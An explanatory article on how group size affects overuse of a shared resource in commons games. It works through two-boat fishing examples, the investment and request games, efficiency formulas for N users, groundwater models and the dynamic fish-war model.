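# Commons games with many players: how group size affects cooperation in harvesting a shared resource

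## What is a commons game with many players?

A commons game is a mathematical model of several people who harvest from one shared resource. Each person decides how much to take, and their earnings depend on how much everyone takes. Economists, psychologists and political scientists use these games to study fisheries, pastures, forests, groundwater and irrigation canals. One of the oldest questions about them is how the number of users, which game theorists write as N, affects the outcome. Whether, and how far, more users means more overuse depends on what counts as cooperation and on what else changes when a user joins.

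### A bay with two boats

Ines and Tor fish the same small bay, each from their own boat. Every day of fishing by either of them thins out the fish, so the catch from a day's work depends on how many days they fish in total. In this example, a boat lands 13 crates a day, minus one crate for every day of fishing by either boat that season, and fuel and wear cost the owner the equivalent of one crate a day. If the two boats fish six days between them, each day brings in 7 crates, or 6 after costs, and Ines and Tor together earn 36 crates.

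The bay is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out of it and what one user takes is lost to the others. Roy Gardner, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, call this loss to others subtractability and use it to distinguish common-pool resources from public goods. A breakwater that the two fishers build at the harbour mouth is a public good because it shelters both boats equally, whoever paid for it, and sheltering one leaves no less shelter for the other. But a crate of fish that Ines lands is a crate Tor cannot land. Fishing less resembles contributing to a public good, since it improves everyone's fishing, but the improvement goes mostly to whoever fishes most.

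Economists call the 36 crates the rent, which is the value of the total harvest minus the cost of taking it. Six days gives the largest rent (five days and seven days both give 35), so it gives the social optimum, the total harvest that gives all users together the most. Ines and Tor would reach it with three days each, and each would get 18 crates.

Suppose Ines fishes a fourth day, which lowers each fisher's catch per day by one crate. The extra day earns her 5 crates after costs, but she loses a crate on each of her other three days, so her total rises by 2 to 20. Tor loses a crate on each of his three days and drops to 15. Ines is free riding, which means gaining from the restraint of others without matching it. But Tor can make the same calculation. If Ines fishes four days, he earns 16 by fishing four and 15 by fishing three.

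| | Tor fishes 3 days | Tor fishes 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines fishes 3 days** | 18 each | Ines 15, Tor 20 |
| **Ines fishes 4 days** | Ines 20, Tor 15 | 16 each |

At four days each, neither user can do better alone, because switching to either three or five days would leave that user with 15 crates. Four days each is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no user gains by changing only their own. Both are worse off than if each had stopped at three days.

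The table has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker warn against assuming that every shared resource works like this. If Ines and Tor each wanted only a day's fishing, they would still share the bay, but there would be no problem. A dilemma arises only when the users' choices lead to a result they themselves consider poor and a better set of choices is available to them. Even then, the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of Chicken, two farmers whose fields depend on the same dike may each prefer that the other repair it, but either would do the whole job alone rather than see the fields flood. In an Assurance game, each is glad to do a share if the other does too.

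### The investment game and the request game

Most laboratory work on commons problems uses one of two games. According to the Experimental Economics Center's *Experiments on Common-Pool Resources* (2006), Ostrom, Gardner and Walker (1994) developed the investment game, and Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1992) developed the request game. The investment game has earlier roots, since Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) had already presented laboratory evidence on how users of a shared pool lose its rent.

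The bay is an investment game in miniature. In the laboratory version, each of N players starts with e tokens. A token that a player keeps earns a fixed return, w. Player i puts x_i tokens into harvesting, all players together put in X, and the pool yields

F(X) = aX − bX²

which the players divide in proportion to what each put in. Player i therefore earns

w(e − x_i) + (x_i / X) · F(X).

The first term is what player i earns by staying out of the pool, and the second is i's share of the harvest. In the bay, a is 13, b is 1 and w is 1. A classic experiment used eight players, with a = 23, b = 0.25 and w = 5. With those numbers, the group earns the most when it puts 36 tokens into the pool, but at the Nash equilibrium it puts in 64.

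Because the return falls gradually, there is always a range of investment levels where one more token helps the investor but hurts the group. This makes the investment game a social dilemma in which each player has a reason to harvest too much, even if they all know exactly what the others will do.

In the request game, the pool holds a known amount S, and each player asks for some of it. If the requests add up to S or less, everybody gets what they asked for. If they add up to more, nobody gets anything, whereas overuse in the investment game lowers returns gradually. Suppose S is 12 crates and Tor asks for 6. Ines then does best by also asking for 6, because if she asks for 7 she gets nothing. Six each is a Nash equilibrium and wastes nothing, so here, unlike in the investment game, what is best for each player is also best for the group.

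Seven and five is also an equilibrium, as is every other split that adds up to 12. Twelve and twelve is an equilibrium too. Both players get nothing, but neither can do better by changing only their own request, because the other's request already uses up the pool. The players therefore have a coordination problem, and strategic uncertainty makes it hard to solve. Strategic uncertainty means not knowing whether the others will play the cooperative or the uncooperative equilibrium.

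Adding players narrows the margin between the good equilibrium and the bad one. With two players, the fair share is 6 crates each, and both must ask for 12 before neither can rescue the pool alone. With four players, the fair share is 3, and if each asks for just 4, no player can rescue the pool alone because the other three already claim all 12 crates.

The two games thus give different reasons to expect trouble in a large group. In the investment game the problem is the reward for overharvesting, and in the request game it is doubt about what other people will do. Evidence from one game does not automatically apply to the other, which matters because experimenters have mostly used the request game since about 2000. Its payoffs are much easier to explain to volunteers than the investment game's quadratic curve.

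### What counts as cooperation

Researchers measure cooperation in at least four ways. They compare the harvest with the social optimum, calculate efficiency (the rent a group obtains as a share of the largest possible rent), record whether the stock survives, or count the people who limit their harvest. These measures usually lead to the same conclusion when group size is fixed, but they can lead to different conclusions when N changes, as the bay example shows.

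If three more boats join Ines and Tor and the bay stays the same, the Nash equilibrium falls from four days per boat to two. Total fishing rises from eight days to ten, while the optimum is still six, and efficiency falls from 89 per cent to 56 per cent. Each boat fishes less only because it now competes with four others, but someone who looked only at individual harvests might mistake this for greater restraint. Raw harvest per person is therefore nearly useless for comparing groups of different sizes unless it is measured against each group's optimum.

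A shared resource can survive even when its users harvest it inefficiently. With eleven boats, each boat fishes for one day at equilibrium and clears one crate after costs. Together they earn 31 per cent of the rent the bay could provide, yet the bay still has fish and the boats land 22 crates a season. A researcher who checked only whether the fishery still existed would call this a success. In the request game, a group can also be inefficient by taking too little. If it asks for 6 crates out of 12, it keeps its pool but wastes half of it. If it asks for 13, it overshoots by one crate and scores zero on both survival and efficiency.

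The share of people who hold back is perhaps the most natural meaning of "cooperation", but it too can mislead. If three boats all harvest selfishly for three days each, when the optimum is two, nobody is holding back and efficiency is 75 per cent. If five of six boats keep to the optimal one day and the sixth goes out for four, five users in six are cooperating, but efficiency is again 75 per cent. One free rider can undo the restraint of many, because the fish the others leave make overfishing more profitable. So a finding that people are as willing to cooperate in large groups as in small ones would not by itself show that large groups look after a resource equally well.

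### Three ways to add a user

The effect of increasing N depends on what happens to the resource. In the example above, the bay stayed the same size as boats joined. This is the fixed pool, and it fits a lake whose shore is filling up with newcomers. Part of each boat's loss then comes from sharing the same bay among more boats. Even if they fished perfectly, five boats would earn only 7.2 crates each, against 18 each for two.

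With a growing pool, the resource expands in proportion to the group. This suits comparing a small village that has a small forest with a large village that has a large one. If five boats have a bay two and a half times the size, one more day of fishing lowers everyone's daily catch by 0.4 crates instead of a whole crate. The optimum is again three days per boat.

| | Two boats | Five boats, same bay | Five boats, larger bay |
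|---|---|---|---|
| Days per boat at the optimum | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Days per boat at the Nash equilibrium | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Fishing above the optimum | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Crates per boat at the equilibrium, after costs | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| Efficiency | 89% | 56% | 56% |

Efficiency falls by the same amount in both cases, although each boat fishes two days in the fixed pool and five in the growing one. The extra room does not stop the overuse, because each boat now bears a smaller part of the harm it causes and so fishes more.

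A growing pool keeps the resource per head constant, but it does not quite isolate the effect of group size. In the earlier choice between three days and four, each boat earns 18 crates if everyone fishes three days and 16 if everyone fishes four, whether there are two boats or five. But a boat that fishes four days while all the others fish three earns 20 crates in the group of two and 22.4 in the group of five. The gain from cheating more than doubles, from 2 crates to 4.4.

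To change only the number of people, an experimenter must therefore hold the key payoffs constant: the reward for joint restraint, the result of joint overuse and the gain from cheating. One way is to make earnings depend only on the share, s, of the other players who hold back. A player who holds back could earn 15 + 3s crates and a player who does not could earn 16 + 4s, which reproduces the payoffs of Ines and Tor for a group of any size. If a larger group still cooperated less under that rule, the cause would have to be something about the people, such as how much they trust strangers, whether they think their own choice matters or how easily they can agree. Field settings almost never allow such a clean comparison. Much of the disagreement over the economist Mancur Olson's claim in the 1960s that large groups fail comes from studies that add users in different ways.

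### Where the idea comes from

William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist, made the argument before game theory existed, in lectures he published in 1833. He wanted to know why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted", and his answer, as Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* retells it, assumed that self-interest guided each herdsman. In the passage that The Land Magazine quotes, he says that a farmer who overstocks his own field takes the grass from his own animals, whereas one who overstocks a common takes most of it from other people's. The modern theory began with fisheries. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon (1954) traced most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". He had surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, where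 the number of lobster traps and fishermen had climbed for years but the landings had not. He argued that someone deciding whether to start fishing looks at what the average boat catches, not at how much one more boat adds to the total, so boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers its cost. In the bay, that point comes at twelve days of fishing, when a day's work lands one crate and costs one crate.

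The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous with *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which a herdsman considers adding one animal to a pasture open to all. He gains nearly the whole value of the animal, +1, but bears "only a fraction of – 1" because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. That fraction shrinks as the group grows, from a tenth with ten herdsmen to a hundredth with a hundred. (The argument needs the total damage to exceed the gain, since a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 would leave the group no worse off.) Hardin's main subject was population growth. He credited Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out, did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) calls the essay "conceptually flawed" and finds a better account of the problem in Gordon and the economists of property rights who followed him. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop objected that economists had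 confused common property with a free-for-all, when institutions based on common property had served people well since prehistory. A commons game with a fixed N falls between the two because nobody new can join, as in a community that guards its boundaries, but no rule limits what a member may take.

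## How much does overuse grow as users are added?

Total fishing in the bay would be six days under a sole owner and twelve in Gordon's open fishery. With a fixed number of selfish users, N, the total falls between the two, and a short derivation gives the exact figure for any N.

### The equilibrium for any number of users

Let A(X) = F(X)/X be the average return, meaning what each unit of effort brings in when everybody together puts in X. User i then earns w(e − x_i) + x_i · A(X). If i adds one more unit of effort, that unit brings in roughly A(X), the same as every other unit in the pool, and i gives up the w it would have earned elsewhere. But the extra unit also crowds the pool, so the average return drops a little, and i loses that much on each of the x_i units already there. Writing A′(X) for the change in the average return per unit of added effort (a negative number), i stops adding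 when

A(X) + x_i · A′(X) = w.

The drop in the average return affects all X units in the pool, but user i counts only the loss on their own x_i units. A sole owner would count the loss on all X. When N identical users each hold X/N units, each counts 1/N of the damage, which is why Faysse (2005) calls the basic problem with unmanaged commons the free rider or "1/n" problem.

To get an equation in X alone, replace x_i with X/N. Then use the fact that an average moves towards whatever the latest unit adds, so that A′(X) = (F′(X) − A(X))/X, where F′(X) is what one more unit of effort adds to the pool's total yield. The X's cancel and leave

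F′(X)/N + ((N − 1)/N) · F(X)/X = w.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the marginal return F′(X), which matters to the group, and the average return F(X)/X, which a newcomer sees. With one user, all the weight is on the marginal return, which gives the social optimum. With two users the weights are equal, and with a hundred users 99 per cent of the weight is on the average return. Because the average return exceeds the marginal return in a pool with falling returns, each added user shifts weight towards the higher return and makes more harvesting look worthwhile.

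For the pool F(X) = aX − bX², the marginal return is a − 2bX and the average return is a − bX. Putting both into the equation gives a − bX(N + 1)/N = w, and so

X = (N/(N + 1)) · (a − w)/b,

while each user harvests (a − w)/(b(N + 1)). Setting N = 1 gives the optimum, X* = (a − w)/2b. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, prove that when all players are selfish this is the only equilibrium, and that it does not depend on how many tokens each player starts with.

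The rent falls to zero when the total harvest reaches (a − w)/b, which is twelve days in the bay. In equilibrium, each of the N users takes 1/(N + 1) of that amount, and the same share is left unharvested. Two boats take four days each and leave four, and five boats take two each and leave two. A sole owner takes half and leaves half, which gives the largest rent.

Efficiency follows from the same picture. The rent is a parabola that peaks at X* and falls away with the square of the distance from it, and the equilibrium overshoots X* by the fraction (N − 1)/(N + 1). So efficiency is 1 − ((N − 1)/(N + 1))², which simplifies to

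efficiency = 4N/(N + 1)².

Computer scientists who study games usually invert the ratio, dividing the best attainable welfare by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, and call the result the price of anarchy. The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) applies this measure to the commons. Here it equals (N + 1)²/4N, which is close to N/4 for large groups, so doubling a large group roughly doubles it.

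### Eight users, and other numbers

The running example is the classic eight-player experiment in Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990), *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource*. Each player had 10 tokens, or 25 in another version. With a = 23, b = 0.25 and w = 5, the rent is zero at 18/0.25 = 72 tokens. In equilibrium, each player invests one-ninth of 72, or 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The optimum is a total of 36, or 4.5 each. The rent is 128 at equilibrium, which is 39.5 per cent of the 324 at the optimum.

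The same pool with other numbers of users looks like this.

| Users | Each user's harvest | Total harvest | Total as a multiple of the optimum | Rent | Rent per user | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 1.00 | 324 | 324 | 100% |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 1.33 | 288 | 144 | 88.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 1.78 | 128 | 16 | 39.5% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 68.6 | 1.90 | 58.8 | 2.9 | 18.1% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 1.98 | 12.7 | 0.1 | 3.9% |

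The row for two users matches the textbook case in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025), where each player takes K/3 at equilibrium and K/4 at the optimum. With K = 72, these amounts are 24 and 18.

Most of the loss comes early, with half the rent gone by the sixth user. Going from one user to eight lowers efficiency by 60 points, and the next ninety-two users lower it by only 36 more, because little rent is left to lose. The third user causes the largest single drop, 14 points compared with 11 for the second. The second user adds more effort than the third (12 tokens against 6), but rent falls slowly near its peak and faster beyond it. In this model, keeping a group at three users instead of eight preserves far more rent than keeping it at twenty instead of a hundred, contrary to the intuition that a commons becomes a problem when crowds arrive.

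Someone who tracked only the pool's physical yield could miss the early damage. The pool yields 504 at the optimum of 36 tokens and 528 when two users harvest a total of 48, but costs rise by more than the yield does. The yield does not drop below 504 until a fourth user is added.

### Why each user takes less while the group takes more

In the running example, if the other users put in Y tokens between them, a selfish user earns the most by putting in (72 − Y)/2, or half of the room they leave. This is why, as Falk and colleagues observe, a selfish player harvests less when the rest of the group harvests more. When a user is added, the others cut back, but by less in total than the new user puts in.

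Suppose a ninth user joins the eight. The eight had left 8 tokens of room, so the newcomer would start by putting in 4. The incumbents would then want to cut back, the newcomer would put in more, and so on until all nine put in 7.2. Together the eight incumbents put in 6.4 fewer tokens than before and the newcomer puts in 7.2, so the total rises by 0.8.

The incentive to exceed the optimum also grows with N. Suppose the group is at 36 tokens, equally divided, and one user adds a token. The new token earns 8.75 after costs, and every token already in the pool loses 0.25. With two users, the one who adds the token already holds 18 of those tokens, so that user's net gain is 4.25. With eight users the net gain is 7.6, and with a hundred it is almost the full 8.75. The group as a whole loses 0.25 in every case. As in Hardin's pasture, N changes only the share of the damage that falls on the user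 who causes it.

These results assume that users have enough tokens to put in as many as they want. In the version with 10 tokens each, two players cannot overharvest the pool, because they have only 20 tokens between them and the optimum is 36. Four players would put in everything they had and reach 99 per cent efficiency, because their total of 40 happens to be close to the optimum. Six would also put in everything, but would reach only 56 per cent. From seven users on, the limit no longer binds and the formula applies. In the same way, a shortage of boats or workers can keep a small group from overusing a shared resource even when its members have an incentive to, and the resource may then become badly overused when just two or three more users join. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* contains a related warning that a harmless commons can turn into a dilemma if demand rises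 or harvesting becomes much cheaper.

### A pool that grows with the group

In the earlier comparison of the two bays, efficiency with five boats was the same whether or not the bay had grown with the fleet. Enlarging the pool in proportion to the group divides b by the same factor. This changes neither efficiency nor the ratio of equilibrium to optimal harvest, 2N/(N + 1), because neither formula contains a, b or w.

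In the running example, setting b to 2/N keeps the optimum at 4.5 tokens per user for any group size N. At equilibrium, each user harvests 6 tokens in a group of two, 8 in a group of eight and 8.6 in a group of twenty, approaching 9 as the group grows further. If everyone harvested the optimal amount, each user would earn a rent of 40.5 whatever the group size. At equilibrium, each earns 36 in the group of two, 16 in the group of eight and 7.3 in the group of twenty.

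A richer resource does not change the percentage either. If the price of fish rose enough to double a − w, the eight users would still keep 39.5 per cent of the rent, but the rent they lost would quadruple, from 196 to 784, because rent depends on the square of a − w. A group that thinks a poor fishery is not worth managing may therefore have good reason to change its mind when prices rise.

The exact figures depend on the shape of the yield curve. If the pool's yield rose with the square root of effort instead of along a parabola, two users would keep 75 per cent of the rent and eight would keep 23 per cent. Rent would still fall as users were added, but more steeply.

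### When the best total harvest moves

In the table above, the optimum stays at 36 tokens whether one person or a hundred supply them, because unit costs are assumed to be constant and the pool fixed. One user's token is as productive as another's, so an extra user adds another person drawing on the pool without increasing what it can yield.

Groundwater is different because the value of the water depends on who gets it. Each farmer uses the first water on the crops that need it most, so each further unit does less good on that farmer's land. Gardner, Moore and Walker (1997), in *Governing a Groundwater Commons*, modeled this to study water law in the western United States. In their baseline, a farmer's first unit of water is worth about 220 cents, and each further unit that farmer uses is worth about 10 cents less than the one before. The cost of pumping a unit starts at half a cent and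 rises by half a cent for every unit that anyone pumps, because pumping lowers the water table for everyone.

In a single season of this model, the best total for n farmers is 219.5/(1 + 10/n). This is 20 units for one farmer and rises with each additional farmer, steeply at first, then levels off just below 220. The equilibrium total is 219.5n/(10 + (n + 1)/2), and the two compare as follows.

| Farmers | Best total | Equilibrium total | Efficiency |
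|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 97.6 | 121.1 | 94.2% |
| 20 | 146.3 | 214.1 | 78.5% |
| 100 | 199.5 | 362.8 | 33.1% |

In this model, eight farmers lose 6 per cent of the rent, while eight users of the plain pool lose 60 per cent. Each extra unit of water is worth less on a farmer's own land, which gives the farmer a private reason to stop and prevents much of the overuse that concern for the neighbours would otherwise have to prevent. This protection weakens as the group grows. With a hundred farmers, each one uses so little water that its value to them hardly drops, and the ratio of equilibrium to best total use approaches 2 as more are added, as in the plain model.

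The optimal amount of pumping rises with the number of farmers, so whether a growing community overuses its aquifer has to be judged against the optimum for its current size. Eight farmers pump six times the 20 units that would be optimal for one farmer, but most of that increase is efficient. If a regulator limited the eight to 20 units, they would get only about 37 per cent of the available rent, a bigger loss than their own selfish pumping causes.

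*Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, an undated Indiana University paper built on the same model, compares groups of two and groups of five in a one-period game. The best plan was 17 tokens each for two players and 11 each for five, so the best total rose from 34 to 55. The experimenters had adjusted the benefit function so that a player in either group could earn about the same at the optimum (37.90 against 38.70 in the laboratory's currency). At equilibrium, a player would earn 35.80 in the pair and 30.70 in the group of five, so the predicted efficiencies are about 94 and 79 per cent. The plain quadratic pool would give 89 and 56 per cent. The predicted loss from adding three users therefore depends on how quickly each user's own benefit from harvesting more tapers off.

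These figures are for one season. The outcome is considerably worse when one farmer's pumping this year means that everyone must pump from a greater depth next year. In the 1997 model, ten farmers get 59 per cent of the best outcome over ten periods, compared with 92 per cent in a single season.

### The limit of open access

As N goes to infinity in the plain model, the total harvest approaches (a − w)/b, or 72 tokens in the running example, which is twice the optimum. The average return is then 23 − 18 = 5, the same as a token earns outside. The pool still yields 360, but the 72 tokens would earn as much elsewhere, so the rent is gone. This is the outcome Gordon described for an open-access fishery.

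A small group can also run the pool down to zero rent if its users look only at the average return. Walker and colleagues started their 1989 paper from this assumption, which they took from Gordon. Under it, group size makes no difference. Users in the model above also notice that their own effort lowers their own returns, and this keeps small groups away from the limit. Gordon's assumption has some support from a game that Eva Ebenhöh ran with the running example's numbers. According to EconPort's *Investment Game*, the most basic rule that players reported afterwards was to put in more whenever the pool paid better per token than the alternative and less whenever it paid worse. That rule compares the average return with w, and a group that followed only that rule would settle at 72. The predicted advantage of small groups therefore depends on selfish users accounting for how their own effort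 affects their returns.

A Sri Lankan fishing village shows how a commons gains users. Alexander's 1982 study, summarised in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems*, describes a village that fished with about twenty beach seines, large nets that take at least eight men to haul. Eight owners shared each net and the nets took turns, so one share earned 1/160 of the year's catch. If a man with one share died and left it to two sons, each son would get 1/320. If one of them instead helped build a twenty-first net, each would get 1/168. The family's portion of the catch would nearly double, while every other share would fall from 1/160 to 1/168. The new net would not increase the total catch, yet it would cost about three times a household's annual income and last roughly five years.

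The village's population grew by 70 per cent between 1901 and 1931. Later, a new road, an ice factory and a rise of about 400 per cent in the price of fish also brought in outside investors. By 1971 there were a hundred nets on a site that could use twenty to thirty. The average net was used seven times a year, and much of what the fishery could have earned was spent on surplus nets.

### What the model takes for granted

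According to Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons*, models of this kind assume that the supply of the resource is finite and predictable. They also assume that users are alike, know everything relevant, maximise expected profit, do not interact and cannot change the rules. Ostrom grants that there have been enough real cases of independent users without property rights for the model to capture something, so the question is how much the results depend on each assumption.

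Selfishness seems the easiest assumption to drop, since many people care about fairness. Falk and colleagues modeled players whose satisfaction is the money they earn, minus a penalty for earning less than the others and a usually smaller penalty for earning more. Such players will hold back if the rest do, because they dislike getting ahead of people who are being considerate. This makes equilibria with less overuse than 64 tokens possible. But all eight players will hold back equally only if every one of them minds being ahead. A single player who doesn't will harvest more, the others will resent falling behind, and the group will return to 64 tokens.

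Group size also matters because a larger group is more likely to include a selfish player. If a quarter of people are purely selfish, which Falk and colleagues consider an optimistic guess, the chance that a random group contains none is 56 per cent for a pair, about 10 per cent for a group of eight and about 0.3 per cent for a group of twenty. There are also unequal equilibria in which some selfish players take more and the rest hold back anyway, but these require more than half the group to be fair-minded, and to dislike being ahead a great deal compared with being behind. Falk and colleagues doubt that many people are like that. They conclude that the selfish prediction should do well in a bare commons game even when most players are not selfish. The laboratory groups of eight did finish close to the 64 tokens it predicts.

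That conclusion also depends on the assumption that everyone moves once and at the same time, so each user has to take the others' harvests as given. If each user instead expected the others to match any change token for token, adding one token would mean adding N to the pool. Each user would then count all the damage, and all of them would choose the optimum even with no concern for one another. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* contains a similar formal result, in which suitably designed beliefs about the other player's response lead two players to choose K/4 each. In a game played once, such a belief would be mistaken, because the others choose without seeing what anyone else has chosen.

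## What changes when the stock carries over from one season to the next?

Ines and Tor's bay refills completely every winter, however hard they fish. Most real stocks have to breed to recover, so landing a crate of fish this year also deprives the bay of the young those fish would have produced. A sole owner would take that loss into account and catch less. Ines has less reason to, because Tor will catch a good part of whatever she leaves to breed. According to Sinn (1984), the basic intuition behind the common-pool problem is that users fear others will take and sell part of what they leave behind.

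Economists call this a dynamic externality, to distinguish it from crowding within a season. It is the main reason the farmers in the groundwater model do so much worse over ten seasons than over one.

### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) set out the standard model. Its game has two countries, but the argument works for any number of users, N. Let x be the stock at the start of a season, measured so that an unfished sea holds 1. If the users leave R in the water, the next season starts with a stock of R^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5 by the next season. Each user's satisfaction from a season is the logarithm of their catch, so a 1 per cent larger catch adds the same satisfaction whether the catch is large or small. Users value next season's satisfaction at δ times this season's. Fishing costs nothing and no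 user's catch affects the price of another's, so users affect each other only through the stock.

Suppose that every user takes a constant share of whatever stock there is. A stock that is 1 per cent larger today then means a catch 1 per cent larger today, α per cent larger next season, α² per cent larger the season after, and so on. Adding these up with their discounts, a 1 per cent larger stock is worth 1 + αδ + (αδ)² + … = 1/(1 − αδ) times as much as a 1 per cent larger catch today. Next season's stock is R^α and counts at δ, so a user who catches c is in effect choosing c to maximise

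log c + (αδ/(1 − αδ)) · log R.

One more fish adds 1/c to the first term and takes αδ/(1 − αδ) · 1/R off the second. The user stops where the two are equal, at

R = (αδ/(1 − αδ)) · c.

With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, every user is content once the fish left in the water amount to about 0.9 times their own catch. Nobody asks for anything to be left to match the catches of the others. Since the stock at the start of the season is R + Nc, the share left in the water is

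R/x = αδ/(αδ + N(1 − αδ)).

Users who managed the stock jointly would act as one user and leave αδ, however many there were. The formula agrees with the two-country solution. When there is only one species, it also agrees with a 2018 model by Doyen and colleagues for many users and several species, which Da Costa (2025) summarises in *Fishing is not an easy game*.

The stock settles at the level where one season's growth equals the catch. With α = 0.5, this long-run stock numerically equals the share left in the water. The results below are for δ = 0.95.

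| Users | Long-run stock | Long-run catch per season, all users | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, managing jointly | 0.475 | 0.249 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.214 | 89.5% |
| 5 | 0.153 | 0.130 | 57.9% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.076 | 36.0% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 5.2% |

This model has no rent, so efficiency here means the share of every jointly managed catch that would leave users as well off as racing for the fish. With ten users, it is 36 per cent. This is slightly higher than the ratio of long-run catches, which is 31 per cent (0.076 against 0.249), because a race that begins with a healthy stock yields large catches in the first few seasons.

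In the one-season pool, two users who overharvest bring in more than a sole owner would, though at too high a cost. When the stock carries over, they soon bring in less. Ten users take 92 per cent of the stock every season, compared with 52.5 per cent under joint management, but end up with less than a third as much fish.

These efficiencies are close to those of the one-season pool, where ten users keep 33 per cent of the rent, but this is partly a coincidence of the parameter values. Efficiency in the fish war is N/(αδ + N(1 − αδ))^(1/(1 − αδ)). If αδ were exactly one half, this would reduce to the one-season formula, 4N/(N + 1)², because users in both games would maximise their own harvest multiplied by the room or fish left over. If users were more patient or the stock grew differently, the figures would differ more. The model still shows that breeding alone, without crowding, can produce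 losses as large as those from crowding.

If growth is B·R^α, raising B in proportion to the number of users leaves the same share of the stock unharvested as keeping B fixed would, just as enlarging the one-season pool left its efficiency unchanged.

How much newcomers value the future can matter more than how many of them join. Levhari and Mirman let their two countries discount the future differently, and the stopping rule above covers that case too. A user with δ = 0.5 stops fishing only when the fish left amount to a third of their own catch. This user takes 2.7 times as much as a user with δ = 0.95, and so depletes the stock as much as 2.7 patient newcomers would. A user with a boat loan to pay off or a licence about to expire may discount the future this heavily.

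If the stock multiplies by a fixed factor r each season, with no limit to its growth, users in the race leave δ/(δ + N(1 − δ)) of it, so it grows only if r exceeds 1 + N(1 − δ)/δ. Da Costa points out that for two equally patient countries there is always a range of growth rates at which joint management lets the stock grow for ever and competition drives it to extinction. Each extra user widens that range. If the stock grows by 30 per cent a season before fishing and δ = 0.95, it still rises by about 3 per cent a season with five users racing, but with six it falls by about 1 per cent a season until nothing is left.

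### Why watching the stock makes the race worse

Each user in the fish war follows a rule that sets their catch based only on the current size of the stock, not on who caught what in the past. Game theorists call this a Markov or feedback strategy. A set of these rules, one for each user, is a Markov-perfect equilibrium if no user could do better by changing their own rule, whatever the size of the stock.

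The alternative is a plan fixed in advance, which game theorists call an open-loop strategy. Before the first season, each user chooses a catch for every season and then keeps to those choices. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, solved the two-user fish war both ways. The selfish equilibrium is exactly the joint optimum under fixed plans, but it is the overfished outcome in the table when users follow rules that set the catch according to the current stock.

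The reason is that when one user spares a fish, others who set their catch by the size of the stock will see more fish next season and catch more. With two users, the rival takes 34 per cent of the extra stock. With five users, the other four take 68 per cent, and with ten, the other nine take 83 per cent. Each user therefore saves as if saving were taxed at those rates. The share left in the water is the sole owner's 47.5 per cent multiplied by the part of the extra stock that the others do not take, so ten users leave 0.475 × 0.175, or 8.3 per cent.

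If the others have fixed their catches, there is no such tax, because whatever a user spares, together with its offspring, is still there for that user to catch. A user who takes too much also bears the whole later shortage, because everyone else still lands their fixed amounts. Each user then saves as a sole owner would, whatever the value of N. So in this model, having more users does damage only because users adjust their catches to the stock.

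Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could use this. Each user would independently submit a schedule of catches for several years, and the regulator would enforce it. No user could gain by breaking their own schedule while the others kept theirs. They contrast this with ordinary quotas, which users often have a reason to exceed. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, since a regulator who assigned the same tonnages as quotas would create the same incentives in this model, as long as the tonnages did not change with the stock. Fishery managers usually adjust quotas to each new estimate of the stock, for good biological reasons, and this brings the problem back.

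The result also depends on special conditions. Fixed plans lose their advantage if one user's harvest directly hurts the others, for example by lowering the price of fish or raising the cost of pumping groundwater. Chance is also a problem, because a group that kept to its planned catches after a bad breeding year could wipe out the stock. Economists have largely stopped treating fixed plans as a description of how people behave, because few users would stick to a plan that no longer suited them. There is also no general theorem that fixed plans do better, and Amir and Nannerup note that they can do worse in other games.

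In this model, more information can either help or hurt users. Those who know nothing about the stock after the first day do best, and those who know only its current size do worst. Users who remember past catches can end up anywhere in between, because memory lets them punish anyone who overfishes.

### Equilibria that spare the fish

Users who respond only to the stock do not always overfish. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) worked out what every Markov-perfect equilibrium of games like the fish war looks like, and gave an example in which the users catch too little. They also proved that in all of these equilibria the users get lower payoffs than they could have had.

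A small example shows how users can end up sparing too many fish. Suppose the growth law, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 stay the same, but users care about the number of fish they catch instead of its logarithm. Joint management would still keep the stock at 0.475. Now suppose each user follows this rule: if the stock is at least 0.6, take an equal share of everything above 0.36, and if it is lower, try to take everything. At a stock of 0.6, the 0.36 they leave grows back to 0.6, so two users can each catch 0.12 every season forever, which is worth 2.4 to each of them today. A user who instead took everything the other left would get 0.48 once and nothing afterwards. When the stock is below 0.6, holding back is pointless because the other user will take whatever is spared. Neither user can gain by changing their rule, so they keep more fish in the sea than is good for them.

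The rule works as a threat even though nobody remembers or punishes anyone, because a raid shows in the state of the stock. But the threat weakens as the group grows. Keeping to the rule is worth 4.8/N to each of N users, while a raid always yields at least the 0.36 that was meant to stay in the water. At most twelve users can sustain the arrangement.

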